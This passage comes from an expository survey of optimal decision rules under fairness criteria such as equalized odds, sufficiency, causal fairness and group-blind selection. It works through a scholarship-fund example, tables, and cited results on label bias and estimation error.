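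The condition holds if no base rate exceeds c, because everyone selected has a score of at least c. Zeng and colleagues therefore expect it to hold where places are scarce, as in hiring and school admissions, or where false positives are costly, as in lending.

They also prove that when the condition does not hold, there are cases where no cutoff rule is optimal. In one such case, there is a large majority and a small, highly qualified minority, and the majority's precision at c is below the minority's base rate. Let t be the lowest cutoff at which the majority's precision exceeds that base rate. If a fraction δ₂ of the majority scores between c + δ₁ and t, and the majority makes up more than 2/(2 + δ₁δ₂) of the population, no cutoff rule is optimal.

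Any ordinary cutoff for the minority gives it a precision of at least its base rate. The majority's cutoff must then rise to about t, which excludes many people worth selecting. If the minority is small enough, selecting its members badly does less harm than raising the majority's cutoff that far. With δ₁ = 0.1 and δ₂ = 0.2, the theorem requires a majority of over 99%, but this is only a sufficient condition, and in the 25-place example the majority is 91% of the pool.

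Zeng and colleagues hold that fairness within a group requires, at minimum, selecting its most qualified people. Their algorithm first tests whether the condition holds in the data. If it doesn't, they recommend choosing another fairness criterion. That seems sensible, since a rule that rejects the best minority applicants to make the averages match is hard to defend to those applicants.

### Sufficiency

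Sufficiency requires both equal precision and an equal false omission rate, which is the share of people passed over who have the outcome. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, find the best rule under both requirements when scores take a limited number of values and are calibrated within each group.

If scores satisfy demographic parity, meaning that their distribution is the same across groups, then any rule based only on the score satisfies it too. The same is true of equalized odds, which requires the distribution to be the same across groups among people with the same outcome. Scores calibrated within groups satisfy sufficiency, but a single cutoff on those scores usually does not, because the groups' score distributions differ on each side of the cutoff (infra-marginality).

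Their analysis starts with one group. Write π for its base rate, μ for its selection rate, p for its precision and q for its false omission rate. The people selected and the people passed over together make up the group, so

π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

For a given selection rate, choosing from the top down gives the highest possible p and the lowest possible q. The decision maker can reach less extreme pairs by mixing that rule with a lottery that gives everyone in the group the same chance μ of selection. Giving the lottery more weight moves both p and q closer to π. A pair (p, q) satisfies sufficiency if the decision maker can reach it in both groups, and it determines each group's selection rate, μ = (π − q)/(p − q).

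For the scholarship fund, the best such pair is a precision of about 70.8% and a false omission rate of about 25.4%. Group A gets 45.4 places and group B gets 14.6, with 42.5 expected successes. The fund selects A from the top down, but the top 14.6 people in B would have a precision of 73.7%, which is too high. The fund could fix this by using B's cutoff about 93% of the time and drawing names from all of B the rest of the time. Most people in that draw would have a score of 0.2.

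Sufficiency, like equalized odds, can require the fund to waste information about one group, though here that group is B rather than A. Both criteria impose two conditions on the two cutoffs, and the budget adds a third.

Benger and Ligett use the geometry to build an algorithm that needs only calibrated scores and group membership. Since sufficiency and equalized odds are generally incompatible, they also look for the rule that comes closest to equalized odds among those that satisfy sufficiency. They report that this rule often performs about as well as the best rule that only has to satisfy sufficiency.

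### When the best rule selects from the bottom

The criteria so far compare how often decisions go one way or the other. Wilms and Heitz compare how much people gain or lose from the decisions. They assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome, then average it within each group, either over everyone or over people with a given outcome or decision. A fairness score is any single number calculated from these averages, such as the gap between groups or the average of the worst-off group, which a follower of John Rawls might want to maximise.

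Their Theorem 3.3 shows that every rule that is Pareto-optimal for the decision maker's gain and the fairness score uses group cutoffs, though some may be upper-bound cutoffs. The proof takes a rule that does not use a cutoff in some group and replaces it there with a cutoff rule that gives the group the same average value. This keeps the fairness score the same and increases the decision maker's gain. The proof works for any fairness score of this kind and at any level of fairness, so the theorem covers many criteria that earlier theorems did not.

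When the averages cover everyone in each group, upper-bound cutoffs can arise only if selection helps people with one outcome and harms people with the other. A treatment that cures the sick but causes severe side effects in healthy people meets this condition, while a scholarship that benefits every recipient does not.

Wilms and Heitz illustrate this with two simulated groups. A selected person gains 1 if they have the disease and loses 1 if they do not, so someone with score r gains 2r − 1 on average. The decision maker gains 1 for treating a sick person and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one, so its best cutoff without a fairness constraint is one third. Fairness means a small gap between the groups' average gains. For each group, Wilms and Heitz tried a thousand cutoffs that select the people above them and a thousand that select the people below them, which gives four million combinations.

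When the allowed gap was above 0.18, the best rules used ordinary cutoffs, treating people who scored above them. At a gap of about 0.18, the best rule treated everyone in group 1 and everyone above 0.42 in group 0. For smaller gaps, the best rule treated only those in group 1 who scored below a cutoff, leaving the patients most likely to have the disease untreated.

The formula from the start of this section explains the sequence. Group 1 gains more from treatment on average, so closing the gap means reducing its gain. If k is the price of the gap (divided here by the group's share of the population), treating someone in group 1 adds

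1.5r − 0.5 − k(2r − 1).

As k rises from 0 to 0.5, the cutoff falls from one third to 0. The rule treats more people whom treatment will probably harm, which lowers the group's average gain. Between k = 0.5 and k = 1, it treats everyone. Above k = 1, the only way to lower the gain further is to withhold treatment from people who would benefit, and the rule starts with those who would benefit most. At k = 1.5, for instance, it treats only people with a score below two thirds.

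An ordinary cutoff could also close the gap, but it would have to be high enough to exclude many people who would benefit. In the simulation, such a cutoff was considerably worse for the decision maker than the upper-bound cutoff.

This outcome occurs because the fairness score improves when the better-off group loses. If the aim were instead to raise the average gain of the worse-off group, there would be no reason to harm group 1, and both groups would have ordinary cutoffs.

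The model has no budget. Adding one would subtract m from each person's contribution but wouldn't change the coefficient on r, so upper-bound cutoffs would still be possible. The older criteria can also lead to such cutoffs. Wilms and Heitz credit Joachim Baumann and colleagues with showing in 2022 that predictive parity can require them, as it did in the 25-place example.

Wilms and Heitz also describe the Pareto-optimal rules as deterministic. This is consistent with the equalized odds example because their theorem allows only one fairness score, based on one kind of average. Equalized odds needs two averages for each group, one among people who have the outcome and one among people who do not. Replacing group A's rule with a cutoff could preserve one of them but would usually change the other. Wilms and Heitz name equalized odds and sufficiency as cases their theorem does not cover.

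Even with a single fairness score, the rule may need a lottery at the cutoff if many people have the same score. A cutoff is also just one of many best rules if a person's gain from selection is always proportional to the decision maker's, because every rule that gives a group the same average gain is then equally good for the decision maker.

### Several groups at once

A fund that wants equal selection rates by race and by sex can define this in two ways. Intersectional fairness requires equal rates across every combination of race and sex, such as black women and white men. Independent fairness requires equal rates across races and, separately, across sexes.

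Intersectional fairness is more demanding than independent fairness. A fund choosing among equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men could select all the black men, all the white women and nobody else. It would then select half of each race and half of each sex, which satisfies independent fairness perfectly, but its selection rate would be 100% for two of the four combinations and 0% for the other two.

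*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* treats each combination of sensitive features as a separate group. If the rule can use all these features, the best rule under demographic parity, equal opportunity or predictive equality has one constant cutoff for each combination. Two sexes and five racial groups would mean ten cutoffs. The result covers limits on the differences between rates and limits on their ratios.

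Independent fairness also gives each combination of race and sex a cutoff, but the cutoffs depend on each other. Under demographic parity, each person's cutoff is m plus one adjustment for race and another for sex. If m is 0.5 and the adjustments are plus or minus 0.05 for race and plus or minus 0.03 for sex, the four cutoffs are 0.58, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.42. The fund can't change the cutoff for one combination without changing another, which is why a combination can do badly even when each race and each sex does well on average.

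*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that assign each person to one of several classes without seeing the person's group. A cutoff no longer makes sense with several classes, so the rule adjusts each class's probability for fairness and picks the class with the highest result, sometimes using a lottery to choose between tied classes.

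### Causal criteria under a budget

Some researchers define fairness in terms of cause and effect. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines five such criteria for a college with a fixed number of places. The criteria fall into two families.

The first family of criteria uses the outcome an applicant would have if admitted. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. Conditional principal fairness also depends on whether an applicant would graduate, perhaps from another college, if rejected.

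The second family of criteria concerns what would happen if an applicant's race were different. Counterfactual fairness requires the chance of admission to stay the same, even when the change in race also affects schooling and test scores. Path-specific fairness rules out only some of these effects. For example, a college might object to the influence of race on test scores through access to coaching, but accept its influence through academic preparation.

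In their paper on causal fairness, Nilforoshan and colleagues judge the criteria by imagining decision makers like the admissions committee in the 2023 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. For these decision makers, every Pareto efficient policy uses group cutoffs. A policy is strongly dominated if there is another policy within the budget that all of them prefer. Theorem 1 shows that, for almost every distribution of applicants, every policy that satisfies any of these four criteria is strongly dominated.

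The proof for counterfactual equalized odds relies on there being more conditions than cutoffs. Equal admission rates among people who would graduate determine one group's cutoff from the other's, and the budget then fixes both. The admission rates among people who would not graduate would then match only by coincidence, and a small change in the distribution would make them differ.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, and the scholarship fund illustrates it. The cutoffs that fill 60 places with equal true positive rates give false positive rates of 12.3% in A and 16.2% in B. If the fund cares only about successes and places for group B, other criteria also leave it with rules it could improve on.

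| Criterion | Expected successes | Places for B | A rule at least as good on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 41.3 | 27.4 | Demographic parity (42 successes, 30 places) |
| Predictive parity | 43.3 | 16.5 | Single cutoff (44 successes, 20 places) |
| Sufficiency | 42.5 | 14.6 | Single cutoff (44 successes, 20 places) |

This is a serious objection for anyone who adopted one of these criteria to help group B. It is weaker for someone who thinks equal error rates matter in themselves, because the imagined decision makers give that equality no weight. The theorem also assumes smoothly spread scores. If many applicants have the same score, more policies can be undominated.

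Criteria based on hypothetically changing a person's race can be far more restrictive. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, where the college saw only race and a test score, both counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness forced it to admit everyone with the same probability. With such a lottery, the scholarship fund would expect 23.4 successes. Demographic parity gives group B the same 30 places on average and yields 42 successes.

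The proof of this result starts with the kind of applicant who has the highest chance of admission. The criterion requires this chance to equal the average chance across all the test scores the applicant might have had as a member of the other group. None of those chances is higher than the applicant's own, so the average can equal it only if every one of them does. If the applicant could have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group must have the same chance of admission. Repeating the argument shows that all applicants have the same chance.

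The result depends on the causal model. If the college also knew each applicant's age, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score. If being in one group rather than the other changed every applicant's score by the same number of points, group cutoffs that differed by that number would satisfy the criterion. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such a uniform effect unlikely.

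The fifth criterion, counterfactual predictive parity, is the least demanding. It requires only that, among rejected applicants, the same share in each group would have graduated if admitted. Because this is only one condition, a pair of cutoffs can sometimes satisfy it without being dominated. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it too leads to dominated policies in a common case, where graduation probabilities follow beta distributions (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) and the disadvantaged group has the lower average. The same happens with the scholarship fund, where equalising the share of would-be graduates among rejected applicants leaves B with 13.9 places and the fund with 42.8 successes, both fewer than under a single cutoff.

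## What is the best rule when it may not use group membership?

A decision maker who may not use group membership can still bring the groups' selection rates closer, because other features help predict membership. Applicants' schools, home addresses and interests often differ between groups, so a rule can favour people who resemble members of group B without checking their membership. The best group-blind rule does this by shifting the cutoff separately for each person.

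### A cutoff for each person

Menon and Williamson showed that the best cutoff for someone with features x is c + k(a(x) − c'), where a(x) is their chance of belonging to group A. With c = 0.5, c' = 0.3 and k = 0.2, the group-aware cutoffs were 0.64 for A and 0.44 for B. Under a group-blind rule, a person's cutoff lies between these two, and it is higher the more strongly their features suggest A.

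| Chance of belonging to A | Cutoff | Person's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.60 | 0.55 | Rejected |
| 10% | 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.3) = 0.46 | 0.48 | Selected |

With a single cutoff of 0.5, both decisions would go the other way. The guess about the group can also be wrong. One in five people with the first applicant's features belong to group B, and those people face a cutoff of 0.60 instead of 0.44.

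The shift depends on a(x) because the decision maker knows only a person's average effect on the gap in selection rates. Members of A have a weight of 1/p_A in that gap and members of B a weight of −1/p_B, so for someone who belongs to A with probability a, the average effect is

a/p_A − (1 − a)/p_B = (a − p_A)/(p_A p_B).

This is zero when a equals p_A, meaning the person's features give no information about their group. In the example, where A makes up 30% of the pool, a person with a = 0.3 keeps the ordinary cutoff of 0.5.

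Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, arrive at the same kind of rule by asking which decisions to reverse. They start from the most accurate decisions, which use a cutoff of 0.5. A person's "bias score" is the amount by which reversing their decision would narrow the gap, divided by the amount by which it would reduce expected accuracy. The best rule under demographic parity reverses the decision for everyone whose bias score exceeds a threshold.

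Reversing the decision for the first applicant in the table narrows the gap by 2.38 (in the units of the formula above) and reduces expected accuracy by 0.10, so the bias score is 23.8. For the second applicant, the figures are 0.95 and 0.04, which also give 23.8. When k is 0.2, the threshold is 11.9, so the rule reverses both decisions.

Under equalized odds, each decision has two bias scores, one for each error rate, and the best rule compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold. In a simulated example, Chen and colleagues found that some decisions flipped when the limit on the gaps in error rates between groups was 15 percentage points, then flipped back when the limit was 1 point. Because decisions can flip back, a single number is not enough to rank them from most to least biased.

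Leaving out the group can also make the scores less accurate, which costs successes even without a fairness criterion.

### The scholarship fund without group data

In the scholarship example, a given score predicts the same chance of success in both groups, so the expected number of successes is still 44 when the fund ignores group membership and uses a single cutoff. Ignoring group membership lowers that number only when the fund must also satisfy demographic parity, compared with a fund that meets parity using group membership.

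Suppose the fund knows only each applicant's score. Group A accounts for 75% of the people at 0.8, 50% at 0.6, 67% at 0.4 and 36% at 0.2. To give each group 30 places on average, the fund's best rule selects about 14 of the 40 people at 0.8, all 20 at 0.6, nobody at 0.4, and about 26 of the 110 at 0.2. The people at 0.2 get places only because they are more likely to belong to group B. The fund expects 28.5 successes, compared with 42 when it can use separate cutoffs.

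Now suppose the fund also knows which of two districts each applicant lives in. At every score, 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B live in the south, and among people with the same score, district is unrelated to graduation. The fund can then select every southerner with a score of 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, about 19 of the 26 northerners at 0.8, and about 5 of the 64 southerners at 0.2.

| What the fund can use | Expected successes under demographic parity |
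|---|---|
| Score and group | 42 |
| Score and district | 38.1 |
| Score only | 28.5 |
| Nothing (a lottery for everyone) | 23.4 |

Using district recovers most of the loss, but some of the new decisions are hard to defend. The fund rejects two members of group B who live in the north and have a score of 0.6, while it selects four members of group A who live in the south and have a score of 0.4.

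### Hidden preferences and arbitrary decisions

Some training methods use group membership to fit a model that does not take it as an input. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. They argue that the methods use group membership covertly, treat members of the same group arbitrarily, and give a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than group cutoffs do.

The covert use is clearest when other features reveal the group completely. If everyone in group A lived in the north and everyone in group B in the south, the fund could set a separate cutoff for each district and make the same decisions as with group cutoffs, even though the rule would not formally use group membership.

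If the features only partly reveal a person's group, people benefit or lose according to how typical of a group they seem. Lipton and colleagues show this with simulated data from an employer that has always hired on work experience alone. Men average about 11 years of experience and women about 5, so the employer has hired far more men. Women also tend to have longer hair, which is recorded in the data but has never affected hiring.

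They then trained a group-blind model to equalise hiring rates, using the method by Zafar and colleagues that Menon and Williamson also tested. The model brought the rates close together by favouring applicants with long hair. Some women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the employer would previously have hired, missed out because they had short hair, while some less experienced men got jobs because they had long hair. With separate experience cutoffs for women and men, the employer would have hired the most experienced applicants from each group.

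The hair-length hiring model is unrealistic, but Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern with real applicants. They used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university over 11 years. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added artificial discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained two models on the altered data, one without a fairness requirement and one with it.

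The other features, such as country and field of interest, predicted gender only weakly. A model based on them would rank a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the applicants who gained from the fairness requirement were therefore men whose records resembled women's, while women whose records resembled men's lost out. The discrimination was artificial, so the experiment is weak evidence about admissions at that university. But it shows that a requirement meant to help women can hurt some of them when gender has to be inferred from other features.

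Their proof of the trade-off argument starts with a group-blind rule and makes swaps within each group. Giving each group's places to its highest scorers keeps the selection rates the same and can't lower expected accuracy. So every group-blind rule has a corresponding pair of group cutoffs with the same selection rates that is at least as accurate. For the fund, making these swaps in the district-based rule raises expected successes from 38.1 to 42.

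A similar result holds for criteria based on error rates, by a simpler argument. A decision maker who may use group membership can also ignore it, so the best group-aware rule (a pair of cutoffs under equal opportunity or predictive equality) is never worse than the best group-blind rule.

Lipton and colleagues conclude that an institution that wants equal selection rates should treat the groups differently in the open.

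### Colleges that may not consider race

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about college admissions years earlier. *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality* (Chan and Eyster, 1999; revised version published in the *American Economic Review*, 2003) models an admissions office that cares about both the quality and the diversity of its students. Two groups with different average qualifications compete for a fixed number of seats. If the office may consider group identity, it admits the best-qualified candidates from each group.

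An office barred from using group membership still wants diversity and, as Chan and Eyster point out, can pursue it in other ways. It generally does so by admitting partly at random, which ignores some of the evidence about candidates' qualifications, so it no longer admits the best-qualified members of either group. Chan and Eyster find that a ban always reduces diversity and may also reduce average quality.

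Both outcomes can occur in the scholarship example when the fund sees only scores. Suppose the trustees count a scholarship to group B as worth an extra 0.4 successes. If they may use group membership, they give each group 30 places and expect 42 successes. If they may not, scores predict group membership too weakly to justify passing over high scorers, so the trustees return to the single cutoff. Group B's places then fall to 20, and expected successes rise to 44.

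Trustees with a much stronger preference for group B would react differently to a ban. If they value a scholarship to group B at an extra 1.6 successes, they give all 60 places to B when they may use group membership, and expect 24 successes. Under a ban, they select the 20 people at 0.6 and draw the other 40 from the people at 0.2, passing over everyone at 0.8. The ban then reduces both diversity and quality, because group B gets only about 35 places and expected successes fall to 20.

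Chan and Eyster also find that, even when a total ban raises average quality, a partial ban may raise it more, presumably because it limits the preference for one group while giving the college less reason to admit at random than a total ban does.

Colleges usually know more about applicants than a test score, so they can favour traits that are more common in one group. Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, show that a colour-blind policy leads colleges to put less weight on academic traits that predict performance and more on social traits that stand in for race. Using data on students at several selective colleges and holding applicants' traits fixed, they estimated that replacing race-conscious preferences with colour-blind ones would reduce efficiency about as much as ignoring standardised test scores. In an earlier version, *Color-Blind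 Affirmative Action* (2003), they put the efficiency losses from colour-blind preferences at four to five times those from race-conscious ones.

These are short-run estimates from students who had enrolled at selective colleges. They do not account for how applicants might respond, for example by putting less effort into traits that colleges have stopped rewarding. The loss could also be quite different at less selective colleges.

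### The cost of learning a group-blind rule

The comparisons for the scholarship fund assume that it knows every probability exactly. In practice, it has to estimate them from data. A group-blind rule needs more estimates than a group-aware one because the fund has to predict each applicant's group as well as whether they will graduate.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, work out how much this adds to the error rate under equal opportunity, without a budget. They count the extra errors a learned rule makes compared with the best possible rule of the same kind. Mistakes in estimating people's groups add more to this count when k, the weight on the gap, is larger. If the decision maker knows the groups, k stays below a fixed limit however small the allowed gap is, but under blindness k can grow in inverse proportion to the allowed gap, so halving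 that gap can double k.

The scholarship example shows a similar increase under demographic parity. When the fund can use group membership, it gives each group 30 places at any k between 0.2 and 0.6. It needs a k of about 0.75 if it knows only scores and districts, and about 1.55 if it knows only scores.

Hou and Zhang also prove that better algorithms can't eliminate these extra errors in general. For any method that reliably keeps the gap within the limit, there are populations in which the group-blind version makes extra errors of roughly the predicted size. With a very strict limit and too little data, the predictions may be practically useless.

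The simulations had two groups and five features, and used 1,000 cases to train the model and 1,000 to adjust it for fairness. The table gives the share of wrong decisions.

| Largest allowed gap in true positive rates | Best possible, group-aware | Best possible, group-blind | Learned, group-aware | Learned, group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 15.5% | 21.7% | 17.0% | 25.3% |
| 8 points | 16.1% | 26.3% | 18.3% | 31.2% |

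Tightening the limit from 20 points to 8 raised the lowest possible error rate by 0.6 points for group-aware rules and by 4.6 points for group-blind ones. The learned group-blind rule's error rate was 4.9 points above the lowest possible for such rules at the tighter limit, compared with 2.2 points at the looser one. Some of these extra errors occur because the method aims below the limit to stay within it about 95% of the time.

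Part of the difference between the columns would remain even without a fairness criterion. In this simulation, group membership helps predict the outcome, so a group-blind rule makes more errors.

On real census data, however, barring the rule from using group membership barely reduced accuracy. Hou and Zhang predicted which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000, with gender as the group. At their strictest limit, a gap of 4 points, the learned rules misclassified about 15.1% of people whether or not they used gender. One reason is that the limit itself had little effect on accuracy, even when rules could use gender. Loosening it to 10 points lowered the error rate by only about 0.1 points.

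Chen and colleagues had similarly mixed results with their bias scores. They predicted whether faces in a large set of celebrity photographs were labeled "attractive", with sex as the group. The unadjusted model was 81.9% accurate, and the larger of its two gaps in error rates was 23.8 points. With a target of 5 points, their group-blind adjustment cut that gap to 2.2 points and lowered accuracy to 80.1%.

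Their method did worse on the COMPAS data, which had only 5,278 people. Reducing the gap in selection rates lowered accuracy a lot, and the gaps among new cases often missed the targets. A competing method that used race when making decisions did better. Chen and colleagues blame the sample, which was too small to estimate both reoffending and race reliably. This explanation fits Hou and Zhang's account of where the extra errors come from.

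Wilms and Heitz give an example of a model that came close to constant group cutoffs without using the sensitive attribute when making decisions. They used a training method by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente on the census data on income. The method looks for good trade-offs between accuracy and equal selection rates.

To see what rule the model had learned, they sorted people into 25 bands by estimated probability of a high income and calculated the share of each group that the model selected in each band. When the model aimed only for accuracy, the share selected rose at a probability of around 0.5 in both groups. When the allowed gap in selection rates was 5 points, the rise came at a lower probability in one group and a higher one in the other. The share selected rose gradually instead of jumping from 0% to 100% at a cutoff.

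Explicit group cutoffs were more accurate than Liu and Vicente's model at the same gap, but the model's inability to use group membership does not explain all of the difference. The model was also less accurate when it aimed only for accuracy, and knowing group membership doesn't help in that case because both groups have the same best cutoff. Wilms and Heitz call the resemblance to group cutoffs anecdotal because it comes from one model and one dataset, but they expect other methods that search for good trade-offs to behave similarly.

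### When a group-blind rule makes sense

Group cutoffs provably do at least as well, but some organisations can't use them. Privacy may keep an organisation from knowing applicants' groups, or a contract or the law may stop it from using them. It must then choose between a group-blind rule that pursues fairness and one that does not. If it wants a smaller gap and its estimates are good, cutoffs that vary from person to person give it the most successes possible without using group membership.

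The organisation still needs some data on group membership to estimate a(x), choose k and measure the gap. This data can come from a separate sample, such as past applicants who volunteered the information. Chen and colleagues note that a third party could supply the model that predicts the group, perhaps trained on a similar dataset. The organisation would then never need to ask new applicants which group they belong to.

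Group-blind rules also treat two people with identical records the same way, apart from any lottery. Group cutoffs can treat them differently if they belong to different groups, and some people will object to that however many successes the cutoffs add.

Whether the differences within a group are arbitrary depends on the features behind them. Differences based on hair length are arbitrary because hair length has nothing to do with why an employer might want to hire more women. But if a college wants to help applicants who grew up in poverty, and uses group membership only as a rough sign of it, then favouring poor districts may reach the right people better than a group cutoff would. Equal selection rates between the groups then describe the college's goal poorly, and it would do better to count poverty directly.

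A group-blind rule may not do much to satisfy a decision maker who objects to group cutoffs in principle. When the other features reveal people's groups well, the rule can meet a strict criterion while passing over few strong applicants, but its decisions are then close to those of group cutoffs. If the features reveal little, its decisions look less like group cutoffs, but it may have to pass over many strong applicants to meet the criterion.

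## What must be true of the scores and of the goal?

The swapping argument assumes that the scores are true probabilities and that the goal is a sum of separate contributions, one from each person selected. In practice, scores are estimates, sometimes of the wrong outcome, and the goal may depend on what selection does for a person, on who else gets a place, or on what happens years later. Some of these complications only make the cutoffs less accurate, while others change who should be selected.

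### Calibrated scores that leave information out

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant, however risky, while appearing to treat everyone alike. In each racial group, 20% of defendants would reoffend. For black defendants, the official's algorithm uses details such as prior arrests to assign risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%. For white defendants, it ignores these details and gives everyone a score of 20%. The official then detains everyone with a score above 30%.

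Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and the black defendants are split so that their average risk is 20%.

| Score | Black defendants | Of whom would reoffend | White defendants | Of whom would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 100 | 20 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are calibrated within each group and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet the official detains 20 black defendants and no white ones. If white defendants' actual risks are spread in the same way as black defendants', 20 white defendants also have a 40% risk, and the official releases all of them.

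The damage may not show up in the objective. With 20 jail beds, the official prevents eight crimes, the most possible even with full information about everyone. With 40 beds, the official would have to fill the last 20 with people scored at 20% and would prevent 12 crimes, compared with 16 under full information. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) warns that gaps in information matter most when places are very scarce.

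The way to repair the scores is to use the missing details, not to set separate cutoffs. To detain equal shares of both groups with 20 beds, the court would jail ten black defendants with a 40% risk and ten white defendants picked at random, and it would prevent six crimes instead of eight.

Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by zip code. The example is named after redlining, in which lenders left out information about the group they wanted to harm. If black and white applicants within each zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in high-default areas. Pooling people moves their scores toward the average, so it helps or harms them depending on which side of the cutoff the average falls.

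Nobody can detect this from scores and outcomes alone, because the same scores could come from data that really are uninformative. Corbett-Davies and colleagues know of no evidence that organisations do it on purpose, but carelessness has the same effect. Coarse categories can also hide unequal treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel construct a tool whose low, medium and high categories are calibrated in both groups, even though members of one group are rated "high" at a lower risk.

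Poor information can make a rule look fairer. Hardt and colleagues argued that equal opportunity gives decision makers a reason to collect better data on groups they predict badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel dispute that equalizing false positive rates does the same. Using the Broward County data and a fixed cutoff of 25%, they made black defendants' scores less accurate until the two groups' false positive rates matched. The degraded scores ranked a random black reoffender above a random black non-reoffender only 57% of the time, down from 76%.

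Both sides have a point because they hold different things fixed. A decision maker who chooses the best pair of cutoffs for the available scores never does worse with better scores, because they can ignore the extra detail. One who keeps a single cutoff and adjusts the scores until the rates match may do best on the criterion by discarding information.

### When the record is biased

Courts want to know who would commit a crime, but their data show whom the police arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of error in the recorded outcome "label bias" and think it may be the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. A calibration check doesn't reveal it, because the check uses the same arrest records.

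Suppose the police arrest a share a_g of the offenders in group g and no innocent people. If this share is the same for everyone in the group, a person whose real risk of offending is r has an arrest risk of a_g r. A perfect model trained on arrests predicts a_g r, so a court that wants a cutoff of t on real risk must use a cutoff of a_g t on the arrest score.

For example, let the police arrest 80% of offenders in a heavily policed group and 50% in a lightly policed one.

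| Defendant's group | Real risk | Arrest score | Decision with a cutoff of 30% on the arrest score | Decision with a cutoff of 45% on real risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 40% | 32% | Detain | Release |
| Lightly policed | 50% | 25% | Release | Detain |

With the single cutoff on arrest scores, the court jails the less dangerous of the two. To hold everyone to the same 45% cutoff on real risk, it has to use cutoffs of 36% and 22.5% on the arrest score. The need for two cutoffs doesn't depend on any fairness criterion.

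Under a budget, only the difference in recording between the groups affects who is selected. If the police arrested half of the offenders in both groups, every score would halve, but the order would stay the same, so the same people would fill the beds.

Some fairness criteria are also safer than a single cutoff here. The error doesn't change anyone's rank within their own group, so demographic parity with a fixed number of places selects the same people whether the model predicts arrests or crimes. Equal opportunity also selects the same people, because the police arrest a random sample of each group's offenders, so the true positive rate measured among those arrested is correct. Predictive equality is unreliable because the people with no arrest include offenders whom the police missed, which makes the measured false positive rate wrong.

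This is an argument for demographic parity or equal opportunity when the record may be unreliable, though both usually still have drawbacks. The argument fails if recording varies within a group, for example between neighbourhoods.

Correcting the cutoffs directly requires knowing the size of the gap, and even its direction can be unclear. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that black and Hispanic people who commit drug crimes are more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crimes. For robbery and some kinds of assault, they cite a study by Stewart D'Alessio and Lisa Stolzenberg in which white offenders were somewhat more likely to be arrested. A court that applied a correction based on drug arrests to robbery cases could make its decisions worse. The problem is smaller with loans, because a missed payment is what the lender wants to predict.

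The record can be incomplete as well as biased. Nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released, or whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest using the randomness in human decisions. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and those people's outcomes supply some of the missing data. Predictions can also distort the record used to train the model. Police who patrol where a model predicts crime will record more crime there, which then appears to confirm the prediction.

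Errors in the features are easier to handle. If the police arrest black drug sellers more often than white ones, a past drug arrest is weaker evidence of a black defendant's behaviour. A model that includes race can learn to give such arrests less weight, provided that the outcome is accurate. Similarly, women typically commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that omits sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. In both cases, group membership improves the score, and the cutoff can stay the same for everyone.

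### How accurately can the cutoffs be estimated?

Even with a perfect record, the decision maker has limited data. Demographic parity adds no further difficulty for a fund that sees all its applicants at once. The fund gives 30 places to the highest scorers in each group, without estimating the cutoffs. A lender that decides on applications as they arrive has to set its cutoffs in advance and can get them wrong.

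Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, work out how much error is unavoidable with two groups and a limit δ on the gap in selection rates, but no budget. A rule that breaks the limit can make fewer errors than the best fair rule, so a measure that counted only extra errors would favor such rules. They therefore add a penalty for any gap above the limit, weighted by the rate at which the best fair rule's error falls as the limit is loosened.

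When the limit forces the cutoffs apart and the selection rates change smoothly with them, no method can guarantee an expected loss below a constant times

n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

Here n is the number of people in the data and d is the number of features. A larger β means the chance of the outcome varies more smoothly with the features, and a larger γ means fewer people score close to the cutoffs. The first term comes from estimating the scores and the second from estimating the cutoffs.

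The second term dominates in large samples when γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β), which is 3 with four features and β = 1. With those values, the two terms are n^(−1/3) and n^(−1) at γ = 1, so the scores are the main source of error. At γ = 4, the terms are n^(−5/6) and n^(−5/8), so the cutoffs are the main source. When few people are near a cutoff, errors in the scores do less harm because they seldom change a decision. But the selection rate then hardly changes as the cutoff moves, so it is hard to estimate from the data where the cutoff should be.

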